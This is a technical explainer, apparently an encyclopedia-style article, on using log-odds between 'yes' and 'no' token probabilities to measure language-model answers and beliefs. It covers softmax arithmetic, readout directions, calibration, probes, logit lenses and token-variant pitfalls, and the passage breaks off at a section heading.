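# Log-odds from token probabilities as a measure of what a language model believes in yes/no tasks

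## Tokens, log-probabilities and the yes/no question

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each token is to come next. Tokens are the units of the model's vocabulary and can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. When asked a question such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Answer yes or no", the model computes probabilities for "yes" and "no" before it prints either word. A printed "yes" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99.9%.

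The log-odds combines the two probabilities into one number. It is positive when the model gives "yes" the higher probability and negative when it gives "no" the higher probability, and it is further from zero when the model favours one answer more strongly. Some researchers read it as a confidence score, while others make the stronger claim that it measures the strength of a belief.

### From raw scores to log-probabilities

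At every step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and on its own it means little; what matters is how it compares with the others. The softmax function makes that comparison. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

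Every token has a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the logits might be 4 for "Yes", 3 for "No", 1 for "It" and 0 for "The". Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum, 78.4, gives probabilities of 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013. The model can output the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to these probabilities (sampling).

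A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability of one token at one position. In the toy vocabulary, the logprob is −0.36 for "Yes" and −1.36 for "No". A logprob can't exceed 0 because a probability can't exceed 1. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that a logprob of 0.0 corresponds to 100%. A logprob of −0.69 corresponds to 50%, and −4.6 to 1%. When a word spans several tokens, the word's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs.

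The word "yes" does not always correspond to a single token in the vocabulary. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, note that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has one token for "positive" but splits "Positive" into two, and has separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a start-of-word marker. Anyone measuring the model's answer therefore has to choose which variants to count. The chosen variants are the answer tokens, and their total probability is the answer mass. In the toy vocabulary, the answer mass is 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 is on "It" and "The".

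### The log-odds scale

The definition is a subtraction:

log-odds = logprob of "yes" − logprob of "no"

In the toy case this is −0.36 − (−1.36) = 1. It also equals the difference between the two logits, 4 − 3, because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, which cancels. The logits are computed from the model's final hidden state, and the difference between them depends on a single direction in that state, the readout direction. Papers call the difference the margin, logit difference or log-odds gap, among other names.

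The log-odds converts into a two-way probability, which is the probability of "yes" when only "yes" and "no" are considered. It equals P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), or equivalently 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)). *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this probability to turn any language model into a binary classifier.

| Log-odds | Odds of yes to no | Two-way probability of yes |
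|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 7 | about 1,100 to 1 | 0.999 |

Negative values mirror these, so −3 gives 0.05. Probability and log-odds always rank cases in the same order but space them differently. Going from 0 to 1 in log-odds raises the probability by 0.23, while going from 7 to 8 raises it by 0.0006, although the odds grow by the same factor of 2.7 each time. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds. Mohammadi (2024) uses log-odds in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* for this reason, because contributions from different parts of a prompt can then be added up.

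An example in OpenAI's guide shows how rounded probabilities near 0% and 100% can hide large differences. The model gpt-4o-mini sorted news headlines into categories, and for two of them the top token is displayed as 100% and the runner-up as 0%. The runner-up logprobs are −18.75 and −16.0, which are probabilities of about 7 in a billion and 1 in 9 million, a sixteenfold difference. One of those runners-up is "Polit", a fragment of the winning answer "Politics", so the gap between it and the top token doesn't measure how much more likely the model was to answer "Politics" than "Sports". Only the third headline, about a tennis champion's orchestra debut, has two different categories as its top tokens, "Art" at −0.03 and "Sports" at −4.28, which gives a log-odds of 4.25.

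The log-odds also leaves out the probability of any output other than the two answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.0003 and "no" has 0.0001, the log-odds is about 1.1 in favor of "yes", even though the model is almost certain to print something else.

### What an observer can see

Whether an observer can compute the log-odds depends on their access to the model. An observer who sees only text can repeat a question and count the answers, or ask the model to write down a probability, called a verbalised probability. An observer who also gets some log-probabilities can compute the log-odds directly by subtraction, provided that both answer tokens are among those returned. An observer with the model's weights can also read the hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes between the prompt and the logits. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pinocchio* that many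 of the closed models companies offer over an interface return no log-probabilities, which leaves users with text only.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, use about the simplest kind. They average the hidden states for each of two classes of cases, draw a line between the two averages, and classify a new case by which side of the midpoint it falls on along that line. They say a probe is meant to find out what a model represents independently of what it outputs. Unlike the log-odds, a probe needs cases with known labels.

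Papers use colour names for access levels inconsistently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) calls text-only access black-box, token probabilities gray-box and hidden states white-box. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two levels and puts token probabilities under white-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), grey-box access can include some hidden activations. Because a "grey-box method" may or may not need hidden states, it is safer to name what the observer sees.

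### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Suppose a model answers six questions about capital cities with the following log-odds. The scores are invented.

| Question | Correct answer | Log-odds | Two-way probability of yes | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | yes | 5.0 | 0.99 | yes |
| Is Ottawa the capital of Canada? | yes | 4.0 | 0.98 | yes |
| Is Ankara the capital of Turkey? | yes | 3.0 | 0.95 | yes |
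| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | no | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| Is Istanbul the capital of Turkey? | no | 1.0 | 0.73 | yes |
| Is Toronto the capital of Canada? | no | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Every log-odds is above zero, so every answer is "yes". Three of the six answers are right, so accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from flipping a coin.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one. Three true and three false cases make nine pairs, and the true case scores higher in all nine, so the AUC is 1. If Ankara had scored 1.5, it would have fallen below Sydney, putting one pair in the wrong order and lowering the AUC to 0.89. The calculation doesn't use zero or any other cut-off, so setting the cut-off at 2.5 makes all six answers correct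 without changing the AUC.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 0.75, Giovannotti and Gammerman explain, 75 of them are correct. Here the model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.86 when "yes" is right half the time, so it is badly overconfident in "yes". Six cases are far too few for a real measurement. Researchers usually sort a large set of predictions into ten bins and average the gap between probability and frequency, which gives the expected calibration error. A well-calibrated model can still rank answers poorly. A model that gave all six questions a probability of 0.50 would be perfectly calibrated on them but have an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

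### Where the practice came from

The use of language models to score candidate answers predates chatbots. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) took sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", replaced "it" with each candidate in turn, and chose the version to which a language model assigned the higher probability. This method solved 63.7% of 273 such puzzles, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, applied the same idea to prompts with a few worked examples by comparing the likelihood of each candidate completion. For tasks with two classes, it gave the options meaningful names, "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1, and treated them as multiple choice.

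Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied the method to a model's own answers. They had an Anthropic model answer a question, then showed it the question again with that answer as a "proposed answer". They offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", read the probability of each, and called the result P(True). Kang and colleagues list P(True) as a black-box method, though it requires reading token probabilities.

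Kadavath and colleagues found that, on true/false questions made from existing benchmarks, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except near the ends of the scale, where it was overconfident. Log-odds stretch out those ends, so a difference between log-odds of 7 and 9 is less reliable than its size suggests. The model had more trouble judging its own answers. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUC. Models further trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers rescaled the probabilities.

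Classification is still the most common use. Liu and colleagues asked four open models to label the diabetes risk of 768 patients as HIGH or LOW from their records, and tracked the log-odds as the prompt changed the relative penalty for missed cases and false alarms. A higher penalty for missed cases should push the log-odds towards HIGH, and a higher penalty for false alarms should push them towards LOW. Only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording moved in both correct directions and kept the penalties in the right order. Counting only the final answers would have missed every shift too small to change a patient's label.

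Psychologists use the log-odds for false-belief tests. In one passage, a character puts a book in a box, somebody else moves it to a basket, and the text ends "John believes the book is in the". *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) took the logprob of the start location (the box) minus that of the end location (the basket), using a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 41 open models. The log-odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. The sign was right in 74.5% of passages for the best models and 56.4% for the average model, which is not far above chance. People were 82.7% accurate.

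### What a model answers, encodes and believes

All of these uses make it easy to confuse three separate questions: what the model will answer, what its hidden state encodes, and what it believes.

The log-odds determines the model's answer only under forced choice, where decoding allows only the two answer tokens. A positive value then gives "yes" and a negative value "no". In free-form decoding, the model can generate any token.

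A model's hidden state can encode something very different from its answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half the conclusions were valid and half contained one deliberate error. The model answered YES every time, but its log-odds ranked valid conclusions above faulty ones with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe of its hidden states, tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data, reached 0.964. The log-odds show the same pattern as in the capital-cities table, though the ranking is slightly less accurate. Villuri and colleagues say that the model "knows" the verdict, by which they mean the degree to which a linear classifier can predict it from the hidden state.

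*Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes using the two-way probability of "yes" as a model's degree of belief in a proposition, "assuming we can talk about belief in the model at all". Results from Qwen3-0.6B show how much this interpretation depends on that assumption. By this formula, the model believed all 1,200 conclusions, including the 600 that were wrong, even though ranking the conclusions by score mostly separated the right ones from the wrong ones.

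## How a hidden state becomes one number

The log-odds comes out of the last step of a language model's computation, and that step is simple enough to do by hand. When the model has processed the prompt, it has a list of numbers at the position where the answer will begin. This list is the final hidden state, h. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output vector w, which comes from training and stays the same whatever the prompt. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation known as the dot product:

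logit of a token = w · h

### Deriving the log-odds

Let Z be the sum that softmax divides by. On the log scale the division becomes a subtraction:

logprob of "yes" = w_yes · h − log Z

logprob of "no" = w_no · h − log Z

Z depends on every token in the vocabulary, but it is the same number in both lines, so subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

log-odds = w_yes · h − w_no · h = (w_yes − w_no) · h = u · h

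The vector u = w_yes − w_no is the readout direction. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models towards chosen behaviour, relies on the same identity and credits it to Raina and colleagues (2025). Since u depends only on the output vectors of two tokens, the model uses the same u for a question about capital cities and one about a patient's diabetes risk, and only h differs between them.

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough for an example:

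h = (2, −1, 0.5), w_yes = (1.0, 0.2, 0.6), w_no = (0.4, 0.5, 0.2)

The logit of "yes" is 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.1, and the logit of "no" is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The log-odds is 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7. The readout direction u = (0.6, −0.3, 0.4) gives the same result, since u · h = 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7. The two-way probability of "yes" is 0.85.

Adding (1, 2, 0) to h gives (3, 1, 0.5). Both logits rise by 1.4, but the log-odds stays at 1.7 because the dot product of (1, 2, 0) with u is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Any change to h at right angles to u also leaves the log-odds the same. When h has 896 entries, there are 895 independent directions of this kind.

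The model's behaviour can still change a great deal. Suppose the vocabulary has one more token, "It", with the output vector (1, 1, 0):

| | Original h | After adding (1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "yes" | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Logit of "no" | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Logit of "It" | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "no" | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Probability of "It" | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Log-odds | 1.7 | 1.7 |

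Under greedy decoding, the model outputs "yes" in the first case and "It" in the second. The answer mass falls from 0.78 to 0.42, but the log-odds does not reflect this drop.

### Where exact linearity fails

The identity holds exactly for h as defined here, provided each answer has one output vector and softmax is applied directly to the dot products. Real systems differ from this setup in several ways.

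The most common such step is normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size before the output layer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as the output weights times the normalised state, so the log-odds is linear only in that normalised state. One common method divides each entry by the root mean square of the entries, then multiplies it by a learned weight. With all the learned weights at 1, the state (2, −1, 0.5) has a root mean square of 1.32, and the log-odds is 1.7 / 1.32 = 1.29. Adding (1, 2, 0) before normalisation raises the root mean square to 1.85 and lowers the log-odds to 0.92. A change that would not affect the log-odds if made after normalisation can therefore shrink or stretch it if made before.

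In practice, the distortion mostly affects scale. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) calculated the direction in which changing the state just before the final normalisation raises the log-odds fastest, for many pairs of inputs. The direction was nearly the same for every pair when the task always had the same two answers and the model did not cap its logits.

Pooling token variants also bends the line. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had the model Gemma-2-9B-it choose between digits, and "2" can appear as a token with or without a space or a line break before it. They combined the variants of each digit before subtracting. For a yes/no question the same method gives:

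log-odds = log(sum of exp(logit) over the yes variants) − log(sum of exp(logit) over the no variants)

Two variants with logits of 2.1 each pool to 2.8, while variants at 2.1 and −3 pool to 2.11. If one variant dominates on each of the yes and no sides, the log-odds are almost linear in h. Otherwise, the effective readout direction mixes the variants' output vectors in proportion to their probabilities, and this mixture shifts as h changes.

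Some models also cap their logits. The technical report for Google's open model *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the formula for the final layer:

capped logit = 30 × tanh(logit / 30)

The cap keeps every logit between −30 and 30. It barely changes small values but shrinks large ones. Raw logits of 5 and 0 still differ by about 5.0 after capping, but raw logits of 25 and 20 differ by only about 3.0. The larger logit stays larger, so the log-odds keep their sign, but their size now depends on how high both logits are, not only on their difference. Capping is still in use, and a configuration file for a Gemma 4 model on Hugging Face sets the same cap of 30.

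If a model adds a fixed bias b_t to the logit of each token t, the log-odds becomes u · h + (b_yes − b_no). The extra term shifts the log-odds of every question by the same amount, so the ranking of cases doesn't change, but some answers may flip between yes and no.

Bianco and Shiller used the identity to check their code. They added multiples of the readout direction for "2" over "3" to the normalised final state. This must raise the logit of "2" relative to "3" before any cap is applied, so if the measured log-odds hadn't risen, they would have known they were reading the wrong position or layer.

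### Temperature

Temperature, T, is a setting that makes a model's sampling more or less random. The model divides every logit by T before softmax, which divides the log-odds by T as well:

log-odds at temperature T = (u · h) / T

At a temperature of 0.5, the example's log-odds of 1.7 becomes 3.4, which gives a two-way probability of 0.97. At a temperature of 2, it becomes 0.85, which gives a probability of 0.70. Temperature doesn't change the sign of the log-odds or the ranking of cases, so the forced-choice answer under greedy decoding and the AUC stay the same. It does change the probabilities, and therefore the calibration, so a reader needs to know the temperature to interpret a log-odds of 3.4.

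Pooled variants are an exception here too, because temperature can change which answer the log-odds favours. Suppose "Yes" and " yes" both have a logit of 2, and the only no token has 2.5. At a temperature of 1, the yes variants pool to 2.69, and the log-odds is 0.19 in favour of yes. At a temperature of 0.5, all the logits double. The yes variants then pool to 4.69, the no token has 5, and the log-odds is −0.31, which favours no.

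### Why information can only be lost

In a forced choice under greedy decoding, the model turns the hidden state h into an answer in two steps. It first computes the log-odds, u · h, and then uses their sign to choose the answer. Villuri and colleagues prove that neither step can improve the best possible prediction of whether the right answer is yes.

Anyone who has h can compute the log-odds as u · h and then apply any rule that predicts the right answer from them. So the best prediction from h is at least as good as the best prediction from the log-odds. By the same reasoning, the best prediction from the log-odds is at least as good as the best one from the printed answer. Statisticians call this the data-processing property, and Villuri and colleagues take it from David Blackwell's 1953 work. In the extreme case of their small model that answered YES 1,200 times, the step to a printed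 answer removed everything the log-odds had retained about which conclusions were valid.

The theorem compares only the best possible predictors. A probe fitted to a few dozen labelled cases may be far from the best possible, and it can do worse than the log-odds, which needs no fitting.

The theorem also covers only quantities on the chain itself, and a middle-layer state at a single position isn't on it, because later layers also read other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much this matters by copying internal states from one run of a model into another. The two inputs were versions of a movie review that differed in an adjective and a verb, and the log-odds compared "terrible" with "great". Copying the last state at the last position moved the log-odds exactly as far as replacing the whole review, because the output depends on nothing else. Copying the state at only one of the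 two changed words at an early layer moved the log-odds about half as far as copying the entire layer. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a probe of a middle layer outperforms the log-odds, and this has to be measured.

The hidden state is computed from the prompt, so by the same argument it can't contain more information about the right answer than the prompt does. But the model's layers can make that information easier to extract, which is why researchers compare observers of limited ability, such as linear classifiers, instead of ideal ones.

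### The readout direction and the best separating direction

Training adjusts w_yes and w_no so that the model predicts "yes" and "no" in all kinds of text, including novels and interviews as well as quizzes. This does not require u to point from false statements towards true ones. For example, suppose hidden states have two entries, and the true cases are (1, 1) and (3, 1) while the false cases are (1, −1) and (3, −1). The second entry separates true from false perfectly, but if u is (1, 0), the log-odds are 1 and 3 in both groups, so the AUC is 0.5.

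Real models fall between this extreme and perfect alignment. In the movie-review task, run on the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz's figures imply an angle of about 79 degrees between the readout direction and the average change in the state when the review turns from good to bad. Villuri and colleagues measured the cosine between the readout direction and the line joining the average valid and invalid states. The cosine rose with model size from 0.19 to 0.26, so the angle fell from about 79 degrees to 75. These angles are close to a right angle, but the alignment is well above chance, because two random directions in 896 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in magnitude.

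How well the log-odds track truth depends on how far apart the two groups lie along u relative to the spread within each group, so the log-odds can still be a good guide when the angle is wide. By that measure, Villuri and colleagues found the readout direction as good as a probe's in a model with 4 billion parameters.

The angle also depends on the coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change of coordinates, introduced by Park and colleagues in 2024, that rewrites hidden states and output vectors without altering the probabilities. A simple one multiplies the first entry of every hidden state by 10 and divides the first entry of every output vector by 10. If u was (1, 1) and the difference between the groups was (1, 0), the cosine between them drops from 0.71 to 0.10.

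There is also no single best separating direction to compare u with. One candidate is the line between the averages of the two groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this line with the direction that logistic regression finds, which depends on all the training cases, not just the averages. The two can differ when the cases spread out more in some directions than others.

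The mismatch between directions affects experiments that edit hidden states and use the log-odds to score the edit. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a method to find one direction in the last state such that copying the state's component along it would make the model answer "terrible". Copying that component moved the log-odds about three times as far as copying the whole state. Their two-dimensional example shows how copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. If the state changes by (1, 0) between the inputs and the log-odds rise along (1, 1), copying the whole change raises the log-odds by 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between the two vectors raises the log-odds by 1.207, because the part left out would have lowered them by 0.207. A larger change in the log-odds is therefore weak evidence that an edit has found where the model represents a concept.

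Edits along a probe's direction can also change the probabilities of other tokens. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" and pushed its hidden state from plain verbs such as "maintain" towards forms such as "maintains". Along the way, much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to". Park and colleagues attribute this to a type error, because a probe is a rule for measuring hidden states, and adding it to a state treats it as a state too.

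### Reading the log-odds at earlier layers

The final hidden state is the last of a series, one per layer, and computing the log-odds at each layer could show how an answer forms. The logit lens does this by applying the final normalisation and output weights directly to an earlier layer's state, skipping the remaining layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several other models. For two of these, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the last token the model had read, in more than half the layers.

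Even where the lens gives sensible words, it systematically favours some tokens. Belrose and colleagues put this bias at 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differ by 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues argue that the lens's predictions from successive layers can't be treated as a belief changing in response to evidence, because a rational believer's opinions shouldn't drift in a predictable direction.

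Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction to each layer's state h_ℓ, which gives

log-odds at layer ℓ = u · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

where Norm is the final normalisation, and the matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ are specific to the layer. Training adjusts them to reproduce the model's own final probabilities, with no labels for true and false. The tuned lens thus estimates what the model is going to answer, not what is correct.

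Both lenses can miss a decision that the model has already made. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions in Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. When they copied in the layer 24 state from a run with a different correct letter, the model's answer switched to that letter. Yet the logit lens showed the biggest rises in the chosen letter's score later, at layers 26 and 29. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes more generally that the output weights are one fixed projection, so a concept can be present in a layer without lining up with them. However, a fixed projection avoids a weakness of trained probes, which may learn patterns that the model never uses.

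### What two logits retain about an image

The theorem establishes that information can only shrink on the way to the answer, but not how much or which kind. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple measured both in *What do your logits know?* (2026). They showed images to three open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B, and asked questions like "Is there a gray rubber cube in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the image from the numbers each model computed at the first answer token.

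They used ordinary photographs and computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects whose shape, size, material and colour they knew exactly. They also made versions of each of the 2,400 scenes with increasing amounts of random noise, glass-like distortion or motion blur. Half the questions named an object in the scene (the target) and half named one that wasn't there. All versions of a scene went into the same part of the data, so no probe was tested on a scene it had trained on.

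The probes read several kinds of input. The richest was the hidden state at whichever layer worked best. The poorest was the top two logits, which in practice belonged to "yes" and "no". In between came the logits of all the yes and no variants (about 10 to 13 tokens) and larger sets of top logits, in multiples of the number of layers. Another version imitated a commercial interface by showing only the 20 highest logits for each question and setting all the others to the lowest visible value. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the computer-generated scenes:

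| What the probe reads | Noise level (error) | Target colour (accuracy) | Number of background objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top two logits | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| All yes/no variants | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| About 70 to 80 top logits | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| About 500 to 600 top logits | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
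| Simulated top-20 interface | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.55 |

The hidden state contains nearly all the information about the noise and much of the information about the rest, but two logits contain very little. Predicting which of eight colours was used from two logits had an accuracy of 0.14 for all three models, barely better than guessing. The top two logits reduced the error in predicting noise only modestly, from a baseline of 1.00 to 0.78, although Fedzechkina and colleagues write that they predict it with high accuracy. This may be partly because noise pushes the models towards "no", which makes little difference when the object is absent and the answer is "no" anyway.

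Probes quickly recover more about the target as they are given more logits. With about 70 to 80, they can predict its colour as well as they can from the hidden state. The question often mentioned the colour, as in "yellow sphere", so the researchers separately tested properties that the question left out. Probes could still predict these above chance from the logits of the yes and no variants alone, and with high accuracy from about 20 top logits.

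With the simulated interface, colour accuracy was 0.48 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.56 for LLaVA-7B and 0.36 for Llama-3.2-11B. In a separate test with the same 20-logit limit, probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 questions, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000. A company that returns 20 log-probabilities per token may therefore expose details of an image that its users never asked about.

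The photographs gave similar results. When the question was about something else, a probe of Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden state detected whether a person was in the photo with an accuracy of 0.94. Accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level, from the top two logits and at most 0.58 from the simulated interface.

The two logits thus summarize the decision reasonably well but the input very poorly. The rest of the image can still affect them, though. In another test, Fedzechkina and colleagues asked LLaVA-7B about objects that were present in 1,000 photos. The average two-way probability of "yes" was 0.84 for clean photos. It fell to 0.09 with heavy random noise over the whole photo, but only to 0.35 with the same noise over the object alone. The intact surroundings kept the probability higher, presumably because a street makes a traffic light more likely.

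The log-odds therefore adds together evidence from the object, the effect of the noise and expectations from the background, and an observer who sees only the total can't separate them. A low value might mean that the object is absent, or that it is present but the photo is blurred. For Qwen3-VL-8B, predicting which of the three kinds of noise was present from the two logits gave an accuracy of 0.37, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

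## Making the answer token carry the decision

A model has a logit for "yes" and a logit for "no" at every position of every text, including halfway through a recipe. The log-odds therefore always exists, whether or not anyone has asked a question. It measures a decision only if four things hold at the position where the observer reads it:

- The next token is the answer, not a preamble such as "Sure".
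- Each answer is a single token.
- The observer counts every variant of each answer, such as "Yes", " yes" and "YES".
- Almost all of the probability falls on those variants.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the wording.** Use the same question format, the same instruction to answer in one word and the same order of options for every item. Put the prompt through the model's chat template (the fixed text that a chat model expects around each message) and look at the last few characters, because they affect which variant comes next.
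2. **List the answer tokens.** Use the tokenizer of the model under test, and encode each variant as a continuation of the actual prompt. Keep the variants that are single tokens, and check that no token is on both lists.
3. **Pool the variants.** Run the model once, add up the probabilities on each side, and subtract the logarithm of the no total from that of the yes total. (Computing such a logarithm directly from logprobs is called log-sum-exp.)
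4. **Report the answer mass**, as an average and as a minimum over all items.
5. **Reject items with low mass**, by a rule chosen before looking at the results, and report how many items it removed.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for its next token:

| Token | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| " yes" | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| "YES" | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| "No" | 0.38 | −0.97 |
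| " no" | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| "NO" | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Everything else | 0.04 | |

Comparing only "Yes" with "No" gives a log-odds of −1.20 − (−0.97), or about −0.24, which favours no. Leaving out only " yes" and "YES" gives −0.31. With all six variants, the yes side totals 0.55 and the no side 0.41, so the log-odds is 0.29 and favours yes. The mistake would have been visible in the answer mass, which is 0.68 for the two-token list and 0.96 for the full one.

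Under greedy decoding, this model would still print "No" because it is the most probable single token. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) recommends comparing the largest yes logit with the largest no logit because that rule reproduces the greedy answer. Summing instead estimates how often the model would answer yes if sampled at a temperature of 1. The sum is the better measure of how the model leans, though the maximum better predicts what it prints. The two methods agree whenever one variant dominates on each side.

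Some answers need more than one token. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), where models answer with numbers, "23" can be split into "2" followed by "3". The probability of the whole answer is then the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" given "2". A lone "2" counts as an answer only if the next token ends the reply, since otherwise its probability would include that of "20". The same problem arises with "no" if the model can keep writing, because "No" can also begin "No doubt it is".

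### Reading tokens the model never writes

Jayakumar and Thilak measured how much damage a wrong token list can do by running LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photo. One way to read the model's answer is to compare the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space. Across 9,000 questions, the model never wrote either token. It always wrote " Yes" or " No", because the prompt template ended mid-sentence, where the tokenizer attaches a space to the next word.

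On the hardest 3,000 questions, the model answered " No" 1,644 times, and the two-token rule counted 924 of those answers as yes. Jayakumar and Thilak's counts imply that the rule lowered measured accuracy from 83% to 70%, though the model's output was the same.

The unused logits still carried some information. Among the questions that the model answered with " No", the rule gave yes for 81% of those where the object was present and 50% of those where it was absent. It never turned a yes into a no. The log-odds from the wrong pair of tokens therefore tended to be higher when the object was present, but zero was the wrong cutoff between yes and no. A researcher who looked only at the ranking of cases could easily miss the error.

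Nobody knows how many published results have this problem. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers, and none stated how it read the answers. Five reported improvements smaller than the 6.13-point shift in F1 caused by the choice of tokens alone. F1 penalises both missed objects and false sightings.

A token list that works for one model can fail on another. The researchers' corrected list for LLaVA-1.5 had eight tokens, and it missed every present object on two models with different vocabularies. Lists built from each model's own tokenizer worked on all five models tested, with F1 between 0.80 and 0.92. Searching the printed text for "yes" or "no" failed on InstructBLIP. The decoded text did not begin with the answer, and the search returned yes for every question.

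### How much answer mass is enough

The diabetes study by Liu and colleagues shows the procedure done well. Their prompt told the model twice to respond with exactly one word, HIGH or LOW. For each answer, they summed the probabilities of spellings such as "HIGH", "High" and "high", with and without a leading space. The answer mass, which is the combined probability of the two answers, averaged at least 0.999 for every model and never fell below 0.98 across all 138,240 combinations of patient, model and prompt.

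A little algebra shows what a minimum of 0.98 guarantees. Call the answer mass M. In the worst case, all of the missing probability, 1 − M, belongs to unlisted variants of the less favoured answer. The sign can then be wrong only if the gap between the two sides is no larger than 1 − M, and for M above 0.5 this means that

|log-odds| ≤ log(0.5 / (M − 0.5))

For M = 0.98 the limit is 0.04, so the sign is safe unless the log-odds is very close to zero. The limit rises to 0.22 for M = 0.90 and 1.6 for M = 0.60. When M is 0.5 or below, no log-odds is large enough to make the sign safe.

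The size of the log-odds is much less protected against gaps in the token list. Suppose the model puts 0.9799 on HIGH and 0.0001 on LOW for a patient, which gives a log-odds of 9.2. If the missing 0.02 were really on unlisted ways of saying LOW, the correct value would be 3.9. Very large log-odds depend on tiny probabilities, and even a small gap in the list can leave out far more probability than that.

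*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods of explaining model behaviour, already reported the mass alongside the two-way probability of yes. Cut-offs for rejecting items vary. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* flags any condition where the valid answers among the top five tokens have a total probability below 0.90. It excludes these conditions from analyses that need the full distribution and does not fill in the missing values.

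Rejection biases the sample, because the items it removes are not random. They are likely to be the questions on which the model would hedge, refuse or ask for more information. If they are dropped, the reported results cover only the questions that the model answered in one word.

### A plausible score from almost no probability

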